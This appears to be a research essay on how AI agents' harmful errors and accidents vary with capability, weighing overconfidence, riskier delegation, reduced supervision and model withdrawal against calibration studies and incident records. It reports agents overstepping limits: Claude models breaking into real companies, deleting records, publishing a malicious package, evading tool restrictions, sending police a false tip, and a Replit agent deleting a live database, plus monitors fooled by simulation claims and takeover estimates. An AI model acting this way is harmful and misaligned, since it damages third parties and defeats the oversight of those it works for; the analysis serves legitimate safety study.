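harmful errors per task = share attempted × share of attempts that go wrong × share of mistakes missed

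Suppose a weak agent attempts 10% of the tasks, gets half of those wrong and misses 60% of its mistakes. Its harmful error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. A middling agent attempts 90%, gets 20% of those wrong and misses half of its mistakes, which gives 9%. A strong agent attempts 95%, gets 4% of those wrong and misses a quarter of its mistakes, which gives just under 1%. The middling agent makes mistakes at a lower rate than the weak one and catches a larger share of them, but it causes three times as many harmful errors because it attempts nine times as many tasks.

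These figures don't show whether the middling agent is overconfident, because they don't include its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. It would be overconfident if, for example, it gave itself a 95% chance of success on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time. For overconfidence to explain the peak, calibration would have to get worse between the weak and middling agents and then improve, much as the beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's experiments became overconfident only after a few cases. If all three agents were equally overconfident, the peak would need another cause.

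One such cause is that a weak agent may lack the skill to do much harm. For example, it won't delete the wrong database if it can't work out how to delete one at all. To distinguish this from overconfidence, researchers would have to record each agent's confidence before it acted and check whether the extra harmful errors happened on tasks where it had overestimated its chance of success.

A well-calibrated agent should stop or ask more often when it is likely to fail. The AI company Anthropic studied how people use its models (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). It found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign of some calibration but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

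### Harder work and the mountain guide

The mission-change explanation predicts that as agents become more capable, they will make steadily fewer harmful errors on the same tasks. Accidents in actual use could still increase, because people give more capable agents harder or riskier work.

*How are AI agents used?* lists five changes that make an agent's work riskier:

- The agent gets tools that change things, where before it could only look things up.
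- It works in open environments instead of restricted ones.
- Its tools have higher stakes, such as those that transfer money.
- People use it for a wider range of tasks and in more places.
- AI systems write its tools, which may happen faster than people can check them.

A simple task can still be risky. For example, an agent may be able to transfer cryptocurrency in one step, but a mistake can be impossible to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that agents' failures can do more harm than those of systems that only produce text for people to review. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that broader access, more complicated chains of actions and less human oversight can make agents more capable and efficient, but less safe.

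Anthropic made this point with a mountaineering comparison in the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered this the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Anthropic explained that a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places. The added difficulty and danger, it wrote, "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

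For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave three reasons. A more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or has bad aims. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds harder to follow. People are also tempted to watch it less closely because it usually works well. According to Anthropic's separate risk report, people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

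Craig claims that experienced pilots are safer than those in the killing zone. The comparison with the guide offers a reason why an experienced guide would be more dangerous than a novice, but no reason for the danger to fall later. Anthropic used the comparison to explain its own judgement about one model, and didn't test it by measuring accident rates at different levels of capability.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* likewise predicts that people will use AI systems more and give them more access as the systems become more capable. It also predicts that more capable systems will be more likely to have hidden hostile goals and better able to act on them. It roughly estimates that, without special precautions, the risk is equivalent to a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for systems that triple the pace of AI research, 5% for those that speed it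 up tenfold, and 25% for those that can do all of it.

Those guesses rise at every step, but they are about systems that deliberately work against people. Accidents could still peak earlier. Skorburg argues that agents' unreliability is what protects people from an AI takeover for now. If so, better reliability could reduce accidents while removing an obstacle to deliberate harm.

### An invented example of delegation

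Delegated autonomy is how much people let an agent do without reviewing its work. In this made-up example, as the agent becomes more capable, its delegated autonomy grows and it makes harmful errors on a smaller share of tasks.

| Agent | Unreviewed tasks in a year | Harmful error rate | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Middling | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Strong | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

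The middling agent causes the most accidents, although its risk per task is a quarter of the weak agent's. As can happen with pilots, the number of accidents peaks in the middle but the risk does not. Someone with a single task to delegate should still prefer the middling agent to the weak one.

The later fall in accidents depends on how reliable the strong agent is. It does ten times as many unreviewed tasks as the middling one, so it causes fewer accidents only if its error rate is less than a tenth as high, or below 0.05%. If its error rate is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, it causes 100 accidents and the peak disappears.

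People might respond to every improvement in agents by delegating more, which would keep accidents from falling. This can continue only until agents do all the work of a certain kind without review. After that, a lower error rate will reduce accidents unless the amount of work grows too.

Counting accidents also ignores how bad they are. Suppose an average accident costs $1,000 with the weak agent, $10,000 with the middling one and $1 million with the strong one, because people trust stronger agents with more valuable systems. At the error rates in the table, the total damage would be $2,000, $500,000 and $10 million, so it keeps rising even though the number of accidents peaks with the middling agent. For the argument about catastrophes, total damage matters more than the number of accidents.

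### When people stop approving actions

A user who approves each of an agent's actions has a veto, like a flight instructor. If the end of supervision causes the rise in danger, accidents should jump when users stop reviewing each action, even if the model and its tasks stay the same.

The size of the jump in accidents depends on how good the supervision was. If reviewers stop a share c of harmful actions, removing them multiplies accidents by 1 ÷ (1 − c). Removing reviewers who stop 90% would multiply accidents by ten. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If real users did no better, removing their approvals would increase accidents by only about 16%. A small jump therefore doesn't show that the agent was safe, because the reviewers may have been careless.

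The jump may also be hard to see because users give up their veto at different points, while pilots' instructors all do so at the checkride. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently replaced approvals with looser monitoring.

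Users can give an agent more autonomy even when its capability hasn't grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Accidents with a single model could therefore become more common over its lifetime just because its users come to trust it, which a chart of accidents against capability wouldn't show.

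Developers can also remove supervision in stages. Waymo's first taxis had safety drivers and stayed within a part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. The company opened a fully driverless service to the public only after more than a decade of development. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. But Skorburg considers today's language-model agents almost the opposite, because companies release them with far more capability than reliability. Waymo's record shows that an autonomous system can become very safe at one job, but is weak evidence about agents that people use for almost anything.

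### Withdrawing bad models

Selection predicts that agents will become safer on average as developers withdraw the dangerous ones, even if no individual model improves. This could happen much faster than among pilots, because a fatal accident removes one pilot, while withdrawing a model removes every copy of it. For example, if two models each do half of all tasks and have harmful error rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, the average rate is 0.3%. When the developer withdraws the worse model and the other takes over its work, the average immediately drops to 0.1%.

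The developer first has to find out which model is worse. Developers also retire models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the cost of running them. Users might even abandon the safer model because it asks too many questions. If they gave all its work to the other model, the average would rise to 0.5%.

Some selection happens before a model's public release. Anthropic reported that all the severe incidents it had seen with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, and that it had changed the training in response. This is partly selection, because the early versions dropped out of use, much as some student pilots never reach the checkride. It also resembles learning, because Anthropic used the failures to correct the model's behaviour. Comparing only the final versions of models would hide both processes.

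### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could make three comparisons. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Models of increasing capability, same tasks and permissions | One model, before and after users stop approving actions | One unchanged model over its time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Harmful errors rise, then fall, and calibration is worst at the peak | Little change | Little change |
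| Mission change | Harmful errors fall throughout | Little change on the same tasks | Accidents rise as users assign riskier work |
| End of supervision | Harmful errors fall throughout | Accidents jump | Accidents rise as users stop approving actions |
| Selection | No trend if withdrawn models are included | No change | No change |

The first comparison is much easier with AI agents than with pilots. A developer that has kept its old models can give old and new ones the same task thousands of times, whereas nobody can send the same pilot into the same storm with 60 hours of experience and again with 600. But as with flight simulators, results from tests with nothing real at stake may not carry over to actual use.

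For the second comparison, a developer could choose at random which users keep the approval step. If users chose, those who gave it up might be the ones with the safest tasks. The third comparison requires records of accidents and of how many unreviewed tasks a model carries out at each level of risk. AI companies can count at least part of this activity automatically, whereas aviation researchers have to estimate hours flown.

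## What is known about errors and accidents at different levels of AI capability

Several recent studies have compared how often different AI models fail at the same tasks. Records of accidents in actual use are much less informative, because most are counts like Craig's that don't include the total number of tasks agents carried out.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

One early result resembles the first half of an intermediate peak. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) found that newer models of the time often gave wrong answers where older ones had declined to answer.

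A better model can give more wrong answers this way simply because it attempts more questions.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and they answered questions rather than taking actions. Later studies have tested newer models, including agents, and asked them to estimate their own chance of success.

### Predicted and actual success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted which tasks they would fail better than chance.

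Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend. If overconfidence caused a peak in errors or accidents at intermediate capability, it should rise and then fall as capability increases, and no family clearly showed that. But each family included only a handful of models, so a small rise and fall could have gone unnoticed. Barkan and colleagues also had to switch off reasoning in some models, which could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

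In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. It could decline an offer, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. By design, each model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too much work. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about all the tasks without getting better at picking the right ones.

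There is fairly direct evidence that overconfidence leads AI models to attempt tasks they should refuse. Unlike Sanchez and Dunning's beginners, the models were overconfident from the start, and several became less overconfident as they saw their own failures.

Newer agents are also overconfident on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three agents 100 difficult software tasks. Another copy of each agent's model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. Some averages below are calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.

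| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work began | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after seeing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, with instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more. Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic. But GPT lowered its estimates by about as much for working code as for faulty code, so a user could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

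Kaddour and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and overconfidence, but they compared only three models, which also differ in design and training, so their results can't establish whether one exists. GPT succeeded most often. Before the work began, it predicted its own success rate slightly more accurately than Claude predicted its own, but Claude's estimates were more accurate once the finished code was available.

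Overconfidence can also shrink without any improvement in a model's judgement. A model that always predicts a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 53 percentage points if it succeeds on 22% of tasks, and by 40 points if it succeeds on 35%. If users then assign it harder tasks because it has improved, its success rate may drop back to 22%, and it would again be overconfident by 53 points. Calibration could therefore improve on a fixed set of tasks without improving in actual use.

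### Doubts that arrive during a task

An agent with poor judgement at the start might still stop in time if it noticed its work was going badly. The two studies had different findings on how confidence changes during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate.

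The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan's agents assessed their own progress, while Kaddour's assessed the work of another copy. In both studies, changes in Claude's confidence were not a good guide to when it should stop. For Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failed ones.

Much weaker agents also have difficulty predicting whether they will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed 20% of a set of simulated household tasks, and one with 14 billion completed 37%. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the smaller model estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of every task.

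The same paper notes that successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length, so the number of steps taken can predict the outcome about as well as the agent's stated confidence. A researcher who combines confidence estimates from every step could mistake this effect of length for foresight by the agent. To avoid this, the paper also scores estimates from the first few steps alone.

### Inconsistent failures on long tasks

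Capability may also affect whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

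Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their failures became. This wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. Among attempts at the same task, the longer ones were less consistent than the shorter ones, although they were about equally successful.

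The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less consistently, but this trend was noisy.

A model can be more incoherent, meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error, without being more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance and 0.24 is bias, and a large model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance and 0.08 is bias. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, although both variance and bias fall. In the Qwen3 tests, too, larger models performed better at every level of difficulty, so the results don't show a peak in errors at intermediate capability.

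If copies of a model fail at different times, their accidents will be spread out like pilots' accidents instead of all happening at once. Such failures are also harder to find in advance. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 97% chance that the mistake won't appear in 30 trials.

Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents. They caution that their tasks had clear correct answers. If developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, consistent errors could dominate.

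### Harmful actions in tests

Counting dangerous actions is more useful than counting wrong answers on a programming test, which harm nobody. Anthropic did this after finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a simulated version of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

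Greater capability could explain some of this fall in harmful actions if newer models are better at recognising limits, but there is more direct evidence that changes in training contributed. Anthropic also measured what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it further. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and a reduction in biased reasoning may not explain the whole fall.

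An internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, and it later described its reasoning as biased. Models of similar capability can therefore behave differently. The difference may be partly luck, though, because the research model continued the attack in most reruns.

Mythos 5 performed worse than the other models Anthropic tested, and the company describes it as an outlier. Earlier figures had pointed to an improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists destructive behaviour in 18–25% of certain coding tests for that model and 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. If harmful actions fell, rose with Mythos 5 and then fell again, the peak would depend on one badly behaved model, which is weak evidence that middling capability is dangerous. The tests also differed,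 so their percentages don't form a single trend.

All of these results are harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic didn't report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

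A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would take such actions against a real target.

### Mistakes on real systems

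Two of the real incidents show how an agent can do serious damage while pursuing the task it was given. In both, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. It found a real company with the same name and recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, almost never questioning that assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

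Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic edited the evidence to make the truth clearer, but the edits made little difference until the evidence was unmistakable.

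These reruns resemble an experiment missing from the research on pilots, in which researchers would tell some pilots the true visibility and see whether they kept flying. Opus 4.7 often stopped when it had better information, so misunderstanding seems to explain much of its behaviour. Misunderstanding explains less of the behaviour of Mythos 5, which continued even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Neither result shows that the model overestimated its own ability.

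Agents have also deleted data in ordinary work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. Deleting a database takes little skill once an agent has access to it, so a fairly weak agent can do this kind of damage.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

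In the best-known case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

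Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticized the delay. A busier or less careful office might have acted on the tip.

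Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. This fits one part of the overconfidence explanation, that an agent attempts what it should refuse. But an agent may persist even when it accurately estimates that it is likely to fail, so persistence isn't evidence of poor calibration.

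### Incident lists without totals

Anthropic's report can't show whether stronger models have more accidents. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. We can't calculate an accident rate from a list of cases without the number of tasks, just as we can't calculate one for pilots without the hours flown.

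Where totals do exist, the choice of total makes an enormous difference.

| Runs included | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Mythos 5, with internet access | 9 runs out of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet | 3 in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, which included many other kinds of activity | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

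The first figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the second from Fortune (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and was testing the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. It also counted any action outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations, while the other two rows count only break-ins to real systems. Even so, much of the gap probably exists because most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no reason or no opportunity to attack anyone.

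Even counting the incidents is difficult. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts with internet access. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the total is seven if each run is counted separately. A public incident list can also combine several events in one entry. The summary of the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, covers break-ins at three organisations.

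The rate of incidents also depends on whether they are counted per response or per task. According to hugobowne's notes, Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses (completions). A long task may need 200 responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one case.

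Developers also look harder for some incidents than others. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity tests first and later added lower-risk activity. A model that runs mostly in closely watched tests will therefore seem to cause more incidents than one whose users don't report them. To compare models fairly, a company would need to search a random sample of each model's tasks for the same kinds of harm, and sort the tasks by how dangerous a mistake would be.

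### Why METR judged catastrophic risk to be low

Ordinary accidents and catastrophes may depend on capability in different ways. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that safeguards or training had made them safe.

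The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR was mainly concerned with models that act against their developers' intentions, so we can't infer from its judgement how often a highly capable agent would make an innocent mistake. But the judgement does affect the argument that an accidental catastrophe is unlikely. If today's risk is low because models have limited capability, that supports the claim that weak agents can't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that strong agents rarely make serious mistakes.

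### How the predictions have fared

There is still no randomised comparison of users with and without the approval step, which would best test what happens when supervision ends. Anthropic tested its automatic safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of them, and the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. Some monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Supervision can evidently prevent some accidents, but we can't tell from three known incidents how much the accident rate would rise without it.

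| Prediction | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence: calibration is worst at middling capability | Claude models improved steadily in one study, and Llama and GPT models showed no trend | Contradicted for Claude models, unsupported for the others |
| Overconfidence: harmful errors rise and then fall on the same tasks | Wrong answers replaced refusals in older models, and Mythos 5 did worse than later models | Weakly supported, but training may be the cause |
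| Mission change and end of supervision: harmful errors fall throughout on the same tasks | Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, but Mythos 5 was unusually reckless | Supported for ordinary errors, doubtful for harmful actions |
| Mission change: accidents rise as people assign riskier work | The worst known Claude incidents happened in hacking tests, but no accident rates exist for ordinary work by level of risk | Plausible but untested |
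| End of supervision: accidents jump when users stop approving actions | Safeguards would have blocked some known incidents | Untested |
| Selection: average risk falls as developers withdraw dangerous models | No figures compare accident rates before and after a withdrawal | Untested |
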